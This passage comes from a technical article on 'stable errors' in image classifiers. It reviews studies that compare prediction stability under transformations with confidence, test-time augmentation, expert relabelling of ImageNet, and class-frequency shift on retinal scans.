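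That theorem concerns training on a whole population of images. Eight mild transformations of one photograph test only images close to it, and if the network gives the same wrong label throughout that neighbourhood, it will label all eight copies the same way as the original. The size of such regions in a real network depends on the margins and displacements of its wrong predictions, and finding those requires labelled test images.

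## Measurements on ordinary test images

Few studies of labelled test images report the number of stable errors. Most report only how well stability ranks predictions, usually as an AUROC, so readers have to calculate the count from the other numbers given.

### Early comparisons with confidence

In 2019, Bahat and colleagues tried to detect the errors that a network with 81% accuracy made on ImageNet. They used the divergence under a horizontal flip, as in the original experiment on STL-10, and it reached an AUROC of 0.852, compared with 0.842 for confidence.

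On two smaller benchmarks they also tested Monte Carlo dropout. In the table, "attack-trained" marks networks that had received extra training on adversarial images.

| Score (AUROC) | STL-10 | STL-10, attack-trained | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, attack-trained | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.806 | 0.813 | 0.834 | 0.842 | 0.842 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.803 | 0.809 | 0.834 | 0.847 | – |
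| Divergence under a flip | 0.814 | 0.801 | 0.835 | 0.825 | 0.852 |
| Trained detector | 0.846 | 0.868 | 0.864 | 0.869 | 0.875 |

The divergence did better than confidence by at most 0.010 on the three ordinary networks and worse by more than 0.010 on the two attack-trained ones. Dropout stayed within 0.005 of confidence on all five networks, but it needs dozens of runs per image.

The trained detector did clearly better. It takes the logits for the original image and five transformed copies, puts all six lists in the order of the original's ranking, and keeps only the top 20 classes on ImageNet. A small neural network receives the resulting 120 numbers and predicts whether the classification is wrong. Bahat and colleagues trained it on a labeled fifth of the ImageNet validation images. Such a detector can in principle catch a stable error, because it can learn that certain patterns of logits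 often occur with mistakes, even when the logits hardly change across the copies.

It is unclear how much of the detector's lead over plain confidence comes from the transformations, because the detector also has the advantage that it receives the unchanged image's logits and was trained on labelled mistakes. Measuring the transformations' contribution would require a comparison with a detector trained only on the unchanged image's logits, which the published tables don't include.

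### Errors among the steadiest predictions

The supplement to *Beyond Top-1* (2026) reports a test of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, in enough detail to count errors. The test used six versions of each image: the original, a mirror image, a rotation by 15°, a random change of colours, a blur and a heavily compressed JPEG.

The measure of instability is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two lists of probabilities $p$ and $q$ with average $m$, it is

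$$JS(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}D_{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}D_{KL}(q\,\|\,m)$$

Unlike the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the Jensen–Shannon divergence has the same value in both directions and never exceeds $\ln 2$ (about 0.69). With two classes, if the probability of the predicted class changes from 0.90 to 0.70, the divergence is about 0.03. Six versions of an image form 15 pairs, and the image's score is the average divergence over those pairs.

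The supplement sorts the images into five bins by this score and gives the accuracy in each. Multiplying out gives the number of errors.

| Average divergence | Images | Accuracy | Errors | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.03 | 27,783 | 94.31% | 1,580 | 16% |
| 0.03 to 0.06 | 3,386 | 75.16% | 840 | 8% |
| 0.06 to 0.10 | 3,469 | 68.00% | 1,110 | 11% |
| 0.10 to 0.15 | 4,426 | 61.21% | 1,720 | 17% |
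| 0.15 and above | 10,936 | 57.05% | 4,700 | 47% |

Stable predictions are more often correct. Accepting only the most stable bin would keep 56% of the images and cut the error rate from 19.9% to 5.7%, but that bin still contains about 1,580 of the roughly 9,950 errors. Instability is not a reliable sign of a mistake, because rejecting the least stable bin would remove 6,200 correct predictions and 4,700 errors.

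(The supplement also lists accuracies by quartile. Those figures place the end of the first quarter of images at a divergence of 0.032, which cannot be right if more than half of them lie below 0.03.)

The count of 1,580 errors is based on small divergence, whereas the strict definition of a stable error requires an unchanged class. In a two-class problem, a drop in the winning class's probability from 0.55 to 0.45 changes the predicted class with a divergence of only 0.005, while a drop from 0.99 to 0.60 leaves the class unchanged with a divergence of 0.14. The number of errors that kept their class under all five changes could therefore be higher or lower than 1,580.

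Ranking images by divergence identified errors with an AUROC of 0.797, well below the 0.866 for the entropy of the output on the unchanged image. According to the supplement, confident errors often had a low divergence, as would be expected if a saturated softmax hides small movements of the logits. More transformations would probably not have closed the gap. The correlation between divergence and error rose from 0.31 with the mirror image alone to 0.415 with all six versions, but only to 0.421 with eight.

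Combining the two kinds of score worked slightly better than using either alone. Averaged over every possible coverage, the error rate among accepted images was 6.86% when ranked by divergence, 5.12% when ranked by confidence, and 4.98% when ranked by a weighted sum, with 0.7 on confidence and 0.3 on stability. The weighted sum reduced the error rate by about 3% in relative terms compared with confidence alone, but took six times the computation. The real gain may be smaller, because the supplement doesn't mention using separate images to choose the weight.

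### Six mild transformations on many networks

Kalita and Singh ran 201 evaluations to test whether stability adds anything to confidence. They used CIFAR-10, STL-10, a set of scene photographs in six classes (including buildings and forests) and a set of retinal scans. They scored 1,000 test images in each run, with three runs per combination of network and dataset.

The dog example uses their six transformations, which are much milder than those in *Beyond Top-1*. They compute a consistency score from the results, giving equal weight to label stability and confidence steadiness (one minus the average change in confidence). The table shows how well each score ranked right predictions above wrong ones.

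| Networks and images (AUROC) | Confidence | Consistency score | Label stability alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 0.883 | 0.802 | 0.737 |
| Frozen convolutional, STL-10 | 0.950 | 0.918 | 0.766 |
| Frozen convolutional, scenes | 0.892 | 0.861 | 0.683 |
| Frozen convolutional, all four datasets | 0.876 | 0.819 | 0.700 |
| Frozen transformers, all four datasets | 0.891 | 0.855 | 0.707 |
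| Trained end to end on CIFAR-10 | 0.920 | 0.904 | 0.781 |

A frozen network keeps the weights it learned on ImageNet, and only a new final layer learns the target classes. For the frozen convolutional networks, the consistency score trailed confidence by 0.057 (95% interval 0.043 to 0.073) and took 8 to 15 times as long to compute. Kalita and Singh tried three other ways of measuring the change in confidence, and none came within 0.04 of plain confidence.

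For networks trained end to end (the last row), the gap shrank to 0.016, although the consistency score still beat confidence in only 3 of 42 runs. The other 159 evaluations relied on frozen features. Someone deploying a network today would usually train all of its layers on the target images, so the smaller gap is probably more relevant. The study is a single preprint, and nobody has yet repeated it on full-size photographs with fully trained networks.

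Kalita and Singh don't report the number of stable errors, but their figures imply a minimum. On the scene photographs, the four convolutional networks were wrong about 8.3% of the time, and an average transformation changed about 2.5% of the predictions. Even if every changed prediction had originally been wrong, about 70% of the errors (5.8 of the 8.3 percentage points) would have stayed the same.

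An upper limit for all six transformations together follows from the AUROC of label stability. Two images that tie count as half a success, and a wrong prediction with a label stability of 1 can at best tie with a right one. If a share $s$ of the errors is fully stable, the AUROC can therefore be no higher than

$$1 - \frac{s}{2}$$

An AUROC of 0.683 means that $s$ is at most 0.63, so no more than 63% of the errors on scene photographs kept their class under all six transformations. For the networks trained end to end on CIFAR-10, the same calculation gives a maximum of 44%.

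### Confident predictions and equal margins

A user is most likely to act on a prediction that is both confident and stable. Kalita and Singh looked separately at predictions with a confidence of at least 0.90, about 600 images per run, 15 of them misclassified. Label stability was almost useless for finding these 15 errors, with an AUROC of 0.508. The consistency score reached 0.692 and the logit margin 0.773.

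This is probably because almost every prediction in this group, right or wrong, stayed the same under all six transformations, as the flip inequality would suggest for large margins. The margin is still somewhat useful because it distinguishes confident predictions from extremely confident ones. Individual results are noisy because each run has so few errors, but 0.508 is an average over many runs.

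They also checked whether stability could improve a detector that already uses confidence and margin. Adding label stability to a simple statistical model raised its AUROC by 0.001, and adding the change in confidence as well lowered it by 0.001. These results agree poorly with the small gain from combining scores in *Beyond Top-1*. The harsher transformations in that paper may reveal something that a 2° rotation does not, or a second score may have more to add when there are a thousand classes. Neither study tested these explanations.

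Another experiment tested the redundancy condition, under which stability adds nothing if right and wrong predictions with the same clean logits move equally far. Kalita and Singh divided the 1,000 images in each run into ten bins by margin. Within each bin, they ranked the images by the average length of their logit displacement to see whether the wrong predictions had moved further, which would put the AUROC well above 0.5. The AUROC averaged 0.515 across 84 runs with frozen networks and exceeded 0.5 in fewer than half of them.

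So a wrong prediction moves about as far as a right one with a similar margin, and whether it changes class depends mostly on that margin. This is the best available evidence for why mild transformations reveal so little on ordinary images.

However, Kalita and Singh used only bins with at least five right and five wrong predictions. Each bin holds 100 images, so this excluded bins with an accuracy above 95%, which usually have the largest margins. Errors with the largest margins are also the hardest to overturn. The result of 0.515 therefore describes doubtful predictions better than the confident errors that cause the most trouble.

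### The no-flip certificate

The flip inequality has a practical use that doesn't require transforming the image in question. Kalita and Singh's no-flip certificate starts with 1,000 unlabelled calibration images and runs all six transformations on each. For every image it records

$$R = \sqrt{2}\,\max_k \|\Delta_k\|$$

where $\Delta_k$ is the logit displacement under transformation $k$. At the 5% level, the threshold is the 951st smallest of the 1,000 values. A new image receives a certificate if its margin on the unchanged image is above this threshold.

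If such an image changed class under one of the six transformations, then by the flip inequality its $R$ would be at least as large as its margin, and so above the threshold. If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its $R$ is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the combined ranking. Only 50 of those places lie above the threshold, so the chance that its $R$ exceeds the threshold is just under 5%.

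In 84 runs with frozen networks, 23.2% of the images received a certificate. On average, 0.02% of the images had a certificate and still changed class, well within the guarantee. Certified predictions were correct 98.9% of the time, compared with 82.6% for uncertified ones.

The remaining 1.1% are certified as stable but wrong. At these average rates, 232 of 1,000 predictions would be certified. Two or three of them would be wrong, and hardly any would change class under the six transformations. A person relying on the certificate would have no warning of these errors.

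The rule depends only on the margin, so its high accuracy is the accuracy of predictions with large margins. The calibration adds a guarantee about stability but not about correctness. Tightening the level to 1% cut the certified share to 12.6%, and 97.7% of those predictions were correct, a slightly lower share than before, perhaps because some runs certified very few images. The certified share ranges from 1.2% for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 to 63.5% for transformers on STL-10.

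### Averaging the copies instead of comparing them

Averaging over transformed copies, unlike measuring their disagreement, beat plain confidence on the networks trained end to end on CIFAR-10. With mirrored and slightly shifted copies, averaging raised the AUROC from 0.920 to 0.939. Kalita and Singh had predicted that no score of this kind would beat plain confidence on unaltered test images. On a varied group of 13 networks with retrained final layers, averaging only matched confidence.

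In an invented example, three randomly transformed copies of one image give the predicted class probabilities of 0.54, 0.55 and 0.56, and three copies of another give 0.85, 0.92 and 0.99. Judged by spread, the first prediction is more likely to be correct because its probabilities hardly vary. Judged by the average, the second is more likely to be correct, at 0.92 against 0.55, and predictions with the higher confidence are in fact right more often. Averaging smooths out some of the noise in the confidence while keeping its level, which the spread ignores.

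Averaging can also change which class wins. Shanmugam, Blalock and colleagues (2021), in *Better Aggregation in Test-Time Augmentation*, averaged 30 versions of each image, made from two flips, five crops and three degrees of zoom. The accuracy of ResNet-50 on ImageNet rose from 75.78% to 76.91%. The error rate thus fell from 24.2% to 23.1%, which leaves most of the errors in place. (Not all of these are stable errors, since the average can be wrong even if some of the copies come out right.)

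Averaging also introduces errors, despite the net gain. In ResNet-18, a smaller network, a little over a third of the labels that averaging changed ended up wrong. Shanmugam and colleagues traced many of these errors to the crops. Cropping favours small or off-centre objects, so a photograph labelled "palace" became "dome". Zooming in on an Egyptian cat emphasised the fur, and the network classified it as a tabby. In a set of flower photographs, crops kept the petal texture that identifies a rose but often cut off the white stamen that identifies a bougainvillea.

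*I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better* tested four types of model on three kinds of medical image. Averaging over 50 transformed copies of each image reduced accuracy in 11 of the 12 combinations. The largest drop was for ResNet-18 on images of colorectal tissue, where accuracy fell from 87.0% to 55.4%. The exception was the same network on skin lesions, where accuracy rose by 1.6 points.

Replacing the original image with one transformed copy lowered accuracy by up to 43 points, and using as many as 100 copies recovered only part of the loss. More copies would have restored the accuracy if the copies had merely been noisy. The paper attributes the loss to batch normalization, a component that rescales a network's internal values using statistics recorded during training. These networks had trained only on untransformed images, so the recorded statistics didn't suit the copies. Many copies then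 share an error that the original image didn't have, so their agreement is weak evidence that the prediction is correct.

The medical images were only 28 by 28 pixels, so a 15° rotation alters much of the picture, and all the experiments took about an hour of computing. Shanmugam and colleagues used ImageNet networks that had been trained with flips and crops. The medical result is best taken as proof that averaging can fail badly when a network hasn't been trained on such changes, and as a reason to test averaging on labelled images before using it.

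### How the count depends on the transformations

Every figure so far is specific to the set of transformations used. Kalita and Singh measured how often each of their six transformations changed the prediction of a frozen convolutional network.

| Transformation | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | Scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 2° | 9.8% | 3.6% | 5.2% |
| Brightness × 1.1 | 2.8% | 0.9% | 1.2% |
| Faint noise | 6.1% | 1.8% | 2.0% |
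| Contrast × 1.1 | 2.5% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Slight blur | 9.1% | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| JPEG compression | 21.7% | 5.1% | 3.2% |

On CIFAR-10, many more predictions would count as stable if the checks did not include JPEG compression. The size of a pixel change is a poor guide to its effect on predictions. Brightening changed the pixel values of the CIFAR-10 images about twice as much overall as JPEG compression did, but changed only an eighth as many predictions. The 2° rotation did not move any pixels in the tiny retinal scans, so every prediction passed that check automatically.

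Stronger transformations overturn more wrong predictions, but they overturn right ones too. When Kalita and Singh raised the strength of all six transformations in steps on the networks trained end to end, the AUROC of the consistency score fell from 0.903 at the mildest setting to 0.755 at the strongest, while the AUROC of confidence stayed at 0.920.

Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, study a defence against adversarial stickers that masks one region of an image at a time and classifies each masked copy. They report that only 1 of 8,751 misclassified ImageNet images was "consistent", meaning that every masked copy received the correct label. The figure counts errors that disappeared under every mask, so it does not show that stable errors are rare.

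Their other results show how many errors are stable. One detector they compare raises a warning whenever any masked copy gets a different class from the original, so a misclassified image without a warning kept the same wrong class under every mask. This happened for 37.9% of the errors with masks designed to cover a sticker of 32 by 32 pixels, or 2% of the image. For 8,751 errors, that would be about 3,300 images.

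Correct predictions were stable more often, at 84%. Zhou and colleagues report an accuracy of 91.3% for predictions that passed without a warning, compared with 82.5% for all images. The check therefore halved the error rate, from 17.5% to 8.7%, and the remaining errors were stable. A mask can also cover the part of an object that identifies it, so some warnings on correct predictions do not reflect a flaw in the network.

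The three studies give quite different shares of stable errors.

| Study | Images | Changes to the image | What counts as stable | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Top-1* | ImageNet | Five, some of them strong | Average divergence below 0.03 | 16% |
| Zhou and colleagues | ImageNet | Masks over one region at a time | Same class under every mask | 38% |
| Kalita and Singh | Scenes | Six mild ones | Same class under all six | At most 63% |
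| Kalita and Singh | CIFAR-10, trained end to end | Six mild ones | Same class under all six | At most 44% |

The networks, transformations and criteria all differ, so the table doesn't show which of these matters most. It does show that stable errors aren't rare, since they are between one in six and two in five of the errors on ImageNet under the two definitions used.

None of these measurements identifies the cause of an error, because the researchers changed neither the training data nor the image content that might have misled the network. For any of the 1,580 errors in the steadiest bin of *Beyond Top-1*, the network might have learned to rely on the background, or it might have been trained on too few examples of the true class. The prediction might also be reasonable. Shanmugam and colleagues point to ImageNet photographs that show objects from two classes, such as a piano and a trombone,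 but have only one label. If a network steadily predicts "piano" for a picture labelled "trombone", all of these statistics count the prediction as wrong, and only a person looking at the picture could tell that it was reasonable.

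## Human re-examination of confident errors

A wrong reference label can make a correct prediction look like a stable error. Suppose an annotator mistakenly labels a clear photograph of a cat "dog". A good classifier predicts "cat" by a large margin, and a flip or a little blur won't change the prediction because the animal is a cat. The classifier could assign the same probabilities to the eight transformed copies as it does to those of the misclassified dog photograph.

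Faulty labels also make detectors look worse than they are. In the earlier ranking of ten predictions, the dog photograph in third place was one of three errors, and the AUROC was 0.71. If that photograph had actually shown a cat and been mislabeled, only two errors would remain and the AUROC would be 15/16, or 0.94.

Checking every label by eye is slow, so *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) uses an algorithm to pick suspicious labels in ten test sets and has crowd workers check them.

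### Confident learning

The algorithm comes from *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019). It needs the given labels and a classifier's probabilities for images it wasn't trained on. To get these probabilities, Northcutt and colleagues split a dataset into four parts and compute them for each part with a network trained on the other three.

The first step is to set a threshold for each class. For class $j$, the threshold $t_j$ is the average probability of $j$ over the set $X_j$ of images labelled $j$:

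$$t_j = \frac{1}{|X_j|}\sum_{x \in X_j} p_j(x)$$

A class for which the network tends to be overconfident therefore gets a higher threshold. The algorithm then takes the most probable class among those that reach their own thresholds as the image's likely class. If no class reaches its threshold, the algorithm leaves the image out of the count.

Suppose the thresholds are 0.80 for cat, 0.70 for dog and 0.90 for horse. An image labelled "dog" with a probability of 0.60 for cat and 0.38 for dog reaches neither threshold, so it isn't counted, even though the network's prediction is "cat". At 0.96 for cat, the algorithm would count it as a likely cat. Doing this for 300 invented images, 100 with each label, might give these counts:

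| Given label | Likely cat | Likely dog | Likely horse | Not counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 72 | 8 | 0 | 20 |
| Dog | 4 | 76 | 0 | 20 |
| Horse | 0 | 0 | 90 | 10 |

The 12 images off the diagonal are the suspected label errors. The algorithm estimates the total by scaling each row up to its 100 images, so the 8 suspects among 80 counted "cat" labels become 10, and the 4 among 80 "dog" labels become 5. The estimate is 15 wrong labels, or 5% of the dataset.

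Northcutt and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the method finds all the wrong labels and no others. One condition is that the network's errors never push a probability across a threshold that the ideal probability would not cross. A confident mistake breaks this condition. The misclassified dog photograph is correctly labeled "dog", but the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.96, so the algorithm would include the photograph among the four images labeled "dog" that it lists as likely cats. A confident error by the network therefore produces the same evidence as a wrong label.

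Human review of flagged labels is essential. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, crowd workers confirmed that 51% of the flagged labels were wrong, averaged over ten datasets of images, text and audio. The paper estimates that at least 3.3% of all labels are wrong on average, and at least 6% in the ImageNet validation set. These are lower bounds because workers checked only the labels the algorithm flagged. On CIFAR-10, *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the errors flagged by confident learning did not match well with those that people recognise.

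### Expert review of ImageNet mistakes

Crowd workers struggle with ImageNet's finer distinctions, such as those between similar dog breeds. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) instead reviewed a network's mistakes themselves, as a panel of five. They tested a network with three billion parameters on 20,000 validation images for which an earlier panel had recorded all the valid classes it found. The network's answer matched none of the recorded classes on 676 images.

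No earlier model had given 221 of these answers, so all five reviewers judged each one and discussed any disagreement before a final vote. They found that the prediction was correct or the label was wrong in 140 cases. They then reviewed the remaining 536 again, sorted them by type and overturned more.

| Outcome | Images | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction correct or unclear, or label wrong or problematic | 298 | Labelled "bee", predicted "fly"; the insect is a bee-fly |
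| Confusion of two similar classes | about 242 | Kuvasz and Great Pyrenees, both large white dogs |
| Object outside the thousand classes, predicted as a similar class | about 54 | A chinchilla predicted as a hamster |
| Prediction apparently based on surroundings or other misleading cues | about 52 | "Desktop computer" for a desk without one |
| Unusual example of its class | about 30 | A stove predicted as a hamper |

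The panel overturned 44% of the 676 apparent mistakes. It rated 155 of the remaining 378, or 23% of the original total, as major, meaning that a person who knows the class definitions would find them obviously wrong. In one of these, the network labeled a picture of dough as a jigsaw puzzle. The overturned share was similar in two further checks: 92 of 198 new predictions by a second network, and 47 of 100 errors on a newer set of ImageNet-style photographs.

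Near-identical classes are hard to score fairly. Vasudevan and colleagues found 797 validation images that are exact copies of training images, each labeled differently in the two sets. Many show breeds that are hard to tell apart or objects from several classes. A network that has learned the training label for such an image would be marked wrong for giving that label.

Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, automated this sorting and applied it to 962 models. Their program tries the explanations in order from the most forgivable to the most severe and stops at the first that fits:

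1. The classes overlap. "Tusker", for example, means any animal with tusks, so it is a valid answer for an African elephant.
2. The image shows several classes, such as an ox in front of a barn and a fence, and the prediction names one that the label omits.
3. The prediction and the true class belong to the same group of easily confused classes. Peychev and colleagues defined 161 such groups by hand.
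4. The main object is outside ImageNet's classes, and the model chose a similar one.
5. The object is an unusual example of its class.
6. The predicted class often occurs together with the true one but is absent from this image.

Errors that no milder explanation fits count as severe failures. Missing labels for additional objects explained up to 60% of a model's errors. Once all valid labels counted, confusion within a group explained up to 88% of the remaining errors for organisms but at most 50% for man-made objects. Because the program always assigns the mildest explanation that fits, it can classify a serious mistake as a minor one. For example, if a network misidentified a dog's breed because it relied on the grass, the program would count the error as confusion between two similar breeds.

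### Labelling the images afresh

Reviews of apparent mistakes miss every image on which the network and the label are wrong in the same way. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues avoided this gap in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) by relabelling all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Seven trained annotators drew a box around every prominent object from the thousand classes. About 12% of the original labels were wrong, including those on the 3.8% of images that showed none of the classes. A third of the images had more than one valid label. An earlier round, described in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), covered 625 classes, which left out most wildlife, and found no valid class in about 5% of images.

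When an image's original label is wrong, the model's answer can be wrong too. The ten models that Volkov and colleagues tested gave a valid answer for only 29% to 46% of the images that were originally mislabeled but did show some ImageNet class. By their figures, EVA-02, the most accurate of the ten, disagreed with the original label on about 4,170 of the 48,114 images that had a valid class.

| What the new labels imply | Apparent errors |
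|---|---|
| Original label wrong, prediction valid | about 1,400 |
| Original label valid, prediction wrong | about 1,390 |
| Both valid, or both wrong | about 1,380 |

Only the label was wrong in a third of the apparent errors, and only the model was wrong in another third. The published figures don't separate the two cases in the last row.

EVA-02 must often have repeated wrong labels. The original label was wrong on 4,150 of these images. EVA-02 gave a valid answer on about 1,400 of them and a different wrong answer on at most 1,380. On the remaining 1,370 or more, it must have given the same wrong class as the original label. Scoring against the original labels counts these predictions as correct, so a study that uses those labels would not include them among the stable errors, even if they persist under random transformations. EVA-02 was trained on ImageNet labels, so it may have learned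 some of the annotators' habits along with the classes.

### Label faults under repeated crops

None of these audits tested transformed copies of the images. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) comes close to linking label faults with stability. It used the new ImageNet labels and showed each classifier eight views of an image: the standard central crop and seven random crops with random flips. An image "survived" if the classifier failed to give the original label in every view. For the median classifier, wrongly labelled images survived 5.8 times as often as correctly labelled ones.

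By Guo's count, 11.1% of all labels were wrong. At that rate, a ratio of 5.8 means that about 42% of a typical classifier's survivors have a wrong label:

$$\frac{0.111 \times 5.8}{0.111 \times 5.8 + 0.889} \approx 0.42$$

With only the central crop, 28% of the images ResNet-50 misclassified had wrong labels. Repeated failure therefore makes a label more suspect, and 61% of the images that all 66 supervised classifiers got wrong had wrong labels.

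A separate test used ten crops per image from 200 classes with cleaner labels. ResNet-50 misclassified all ten crops for 989 of 9,766 images, and 28% of those 989 had a wrong label, compared with 6.5% of all the images. Guo counts a label as correct if its class appears anywhere in the picture, so for some of the remaining 72%, the network may have classified a different object in the picture.

An image can survive the transformations without being a stable error. A picture wrongly labelled "pier" survives if the classifier predicts "suspension bridge" in all eight views, but also if it alternates between "suspension bridge" and "cliff". Random crops can also remove much of the picture, unlike a 2° rotation, and with enough crops the classifier can predict even a wrong label. For 78% of the mislabelled images that ResNet-50 missed in the standard view, at least one of 324 zoomed crops produced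 the wrong original label. The work is a single-author preprint, without public code or per-image data so far.

No published study appears to report what share of the errors that keep the same wrong class under transformation come from faulty labels. The 44% of mistakes that Vasudevan and colleagues overturned can't be used as an estimate, because those mistakes could be more or less stable than the rest. Some of the 16% of errors in the steadiest bin of *Beyond Top-1* are probably correct predictions, but nobody has relabelled that bin.

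### Limits of the audits

Reviewers may be too willing to accept an answer they have already seen. Vasudevan and colleagues' panel saw the network's predicted class and confidence next to each image, and the paper reports no comparison with reviewers who didn't. If the display swayed the panel, the 44% is too high. But seeing a prediction can also lead reviewers to evidence they would have missed. In one case, the network predicted "taxi cab" for a yellow car with no obvious taxi markings. The panel identified the city from a bridge in the background, searched for pictures of its taxis, and found that they matched the car's model and number-plate design.

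Volkov and colleagues also showed their annotators suggestions from models, without naming the models, and acknowledge that these may have influenced their decisions. In a case study on difficult images where a language model disagreed with the annotators, the annotators adopted or incorporated its answer about half the time. This could reflect real corrections, undue influence or both.

Even when the model's answer is hidden, the given label can influence the reviewer, who usually still sees it. Guo had one volunteer, who saw no model output, judge whether labels were right. On control images with known answers, the volunteer never rejected a correct label but accepted 4 of 14 wrong ones.

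The review procedure can affect a measured error rate more than the choice of model does. The network that Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed and EVA-02 have similar accuracies on the original labels, 89.5% and 91.3%. After expert review, the first had an error rate of 2.1%, whereas EVA-02's was 8.6% on the new labels. At least 2.9 percentage points of EVA-02's rate come from wrong original labels that it repeated, which a review of apparent mistakes would not examine. The two complete relabellings of the validation set also differ. Guo compared the new labels with a set from 2020, for which raters had accepted or rejected classes proposed by models. The original label was rejected in at least one of the two sets for 9,858 images, but in both for only 3,008.

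Most of this work concerns ImageNet, and its fault rates don't carry over to other datasets. On CIFAR-10, where about 50 people voted on each test image, the most common vote contradicts the label on only 0.8% of images, or about 80 of 10,000. A network with 94% accuracy makes 600 apparent errors there, so wrong labels could explain at most 13% of them. On medical images, a second look may not show whether the label or the model is wrong. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) reports 823 images of skin lesions that every tested model misclassified, where chance would produce between 0 and 3. It lists image properties, biases from training and shared training data as possible causes.

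## Experiments that change class frequencies in the training data

Researchers can test a suspected cause of stable errors by changing the training data and checking whether the errors change too. Kalita and Singh tested class frequencies this way after their networks misclassified more than a third of a set of retinal scans, yet rarely changed a prediction under mild transformations.

The scans come from OCTMNIST, a benchmark of cross-sectional images of the retina. It has four classes: normal, drusen (deposits under the retina, often an early sign of age-related macular degeneration), diabetic macular edema (a swelling) and choroidal neovascularization (abnormal growth of blood vessels). The images are only 28 by 28 pixels.

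### The consistency-accuracy gap

Kalita and Singh summarise a network's behaviour with the consistency-accuracy gap, its accuracy minus its mean consistency score $\bar C$. The consistency score is the same equal mix of label stability and confidence steadiness as in their comparisons on ordinary images. Rearranging the definition gives

$$\text{gap} = \text{accuracy} - \bar C = (1-\bar C) - \text{error rate}$$

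The gap is therefore the mean instability minus the error rate. If the gap is far below zero, the network makes many more errors than its instability could explain.

| Frozen network, OCTMNIST | Accuracy | Label stability | Mean consistency score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.629 | 0.913 | 0.930 | −0.301 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.623 | 0.932 | 0.945 | −0.322 |
| VGG-16 | 0.627 | 0.928 | 0.939 | −0.312 |
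| MobileNetV2 | 0.651 | 0.918 | 0.932 | −0.281 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.656 | 0.935 | 0.948 | −0.292 |
| DeiT-B | 0.611 | 0.935 | 0.946 | −0.335 |
| Swin-B | 0.571 | 0.924 | 0.936 | −0.364 |

On the other three datasets, the gap for the same networks was between −0.002 and −0.070. Leaving out the 2° rotation, which has no effect on the scans, would lower ResNet-18's label stability from 0.91 to 0.90.

The four convolutional networks (the first four rows) were wrong on about 37% of the scans, and an average transformation changed about 8% of their predictions. By the same calculations as for the scene photographs, at least 79% of the errors survived an average transformation and at most 77% kept their class under all six.

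The gap is a crude measure. It can shrink because a network has become less stable, which is not an improvement, and it can be large without any overconfidence. One barely trained network had a gap of about −0.15 even though its accuracy was 79% and its average confidence was only 26%. Kalita and Singh recommend using the gap only as a reason to check the class frequencies and each class's recall, the share of its images that the network identifies.

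### Ruling out poor training

The frozen networks in the table use features learned from ImageNet photographs, which might be stable but useless for telling retinal diseases apart. Kalita and Singh tested this possibility by training networks in several other ways.

| Network and training | Accuracy | Label stability | Gap, test images | Gap, validation images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, frozen, 5 passes through the data | 0.629 | 0.913 | −0.301 | −0.128 |
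| ResNet-18, frozen, up to 30 passes | 0.622 | 0.917 | −0.310 | −0.124 |
| ResNet-18, all layers fine-tuned | 0.742 | 0.877 | −0.156 | −0.021 |
| ResNet-18, trained from scratch on scans | 0.753 | 0.953 | −0.206 | −0.078 |
| MobileNetV2, frozen, 5 passes | 0.651 | 0.918 | −0.281 | −0.098 |
| MobileNetV2, all layers fine-tuned | 0.739 | 0.813 | −0.123 | +0.002 |

Training the final layer for longer made no difference, so too little training of that layer was not the cause. The features stayed frozen, so this result does not show whether they played a part.

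Fine-tuning every layer roughly halved the gap, which suggests that the features do matter. But although MobileNetV2's gap narrowed by 0.158, only 0.088 of that came from higher accuracy. The rest came from a lower consistency score, which isn't a real improvement. Because their hardware was limited, Kalita and Singh fine-tuned on only 20,000 of the 97,477 training images, for at most 15 passes, so full-scale fine-tuning might do better.

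A network trained without any photographs still had a gap of −0.206, and its label stability was the highest in the table. Features learned from photographs therefore can't be the whole explanation.

More accurate networks make fewer errors of every kind, which by itself narrows the gap. To remove this effect, Kalita and Singh evaluated the network trained from scratch at the point in training when its accuracy was 62.0%, about the same as the frozen network's. Its gap was −0.331, against −0.308 for the frozen network. At equal accuracy the gaps can differ only through the consistency score, so training on scans alone had made the predictions more consistent without making them more accurate. The comparison uses a single point from each training run, and Kalita and Singh acknowledge that it doesn't exclude some contribution from the borrowed features. They also didn't test a network pretrained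 on a large collection of retinal images.

In all 33 runs with convolutional networks, the gap on the test images stayed below −0.10. On the validation images, shown in the last column of the table, every gap is much closer to zero, and for the fine-tuned networks it almost disappears. Unlike the test images, the validation images have the same class frequencies as the training images, which suggests that the gap comes from the change in class frequencies.

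### How class frequencies enter the logits

The collection behind OCTMNIST contains 51,390 normal scans but only 8,866 with drusen, according to *Iterative Misclassification Error Training (IMET)* (2025). In the training set, 47.2% of the images are normal, 34.4% show neovascularization, 10.5% macular edema and 8.0% drusen. The test set has equal numbers of each. *Rethinking model prototyping through the MedMNIST+ dataset collection* (Doerrich, Di Salvo and colleagues, 2024) lists the class balance of twelve medical benchmarks. Of these, OCTMNIST has the largest difference between its training and test sets.

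*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) calls such a change in class frequencies "prior shift" or "label shift" and gives the example of using an existing classifier during a disease outbreak. The usual assumption is that the images within each class look the same as before and only the class proportions differ.

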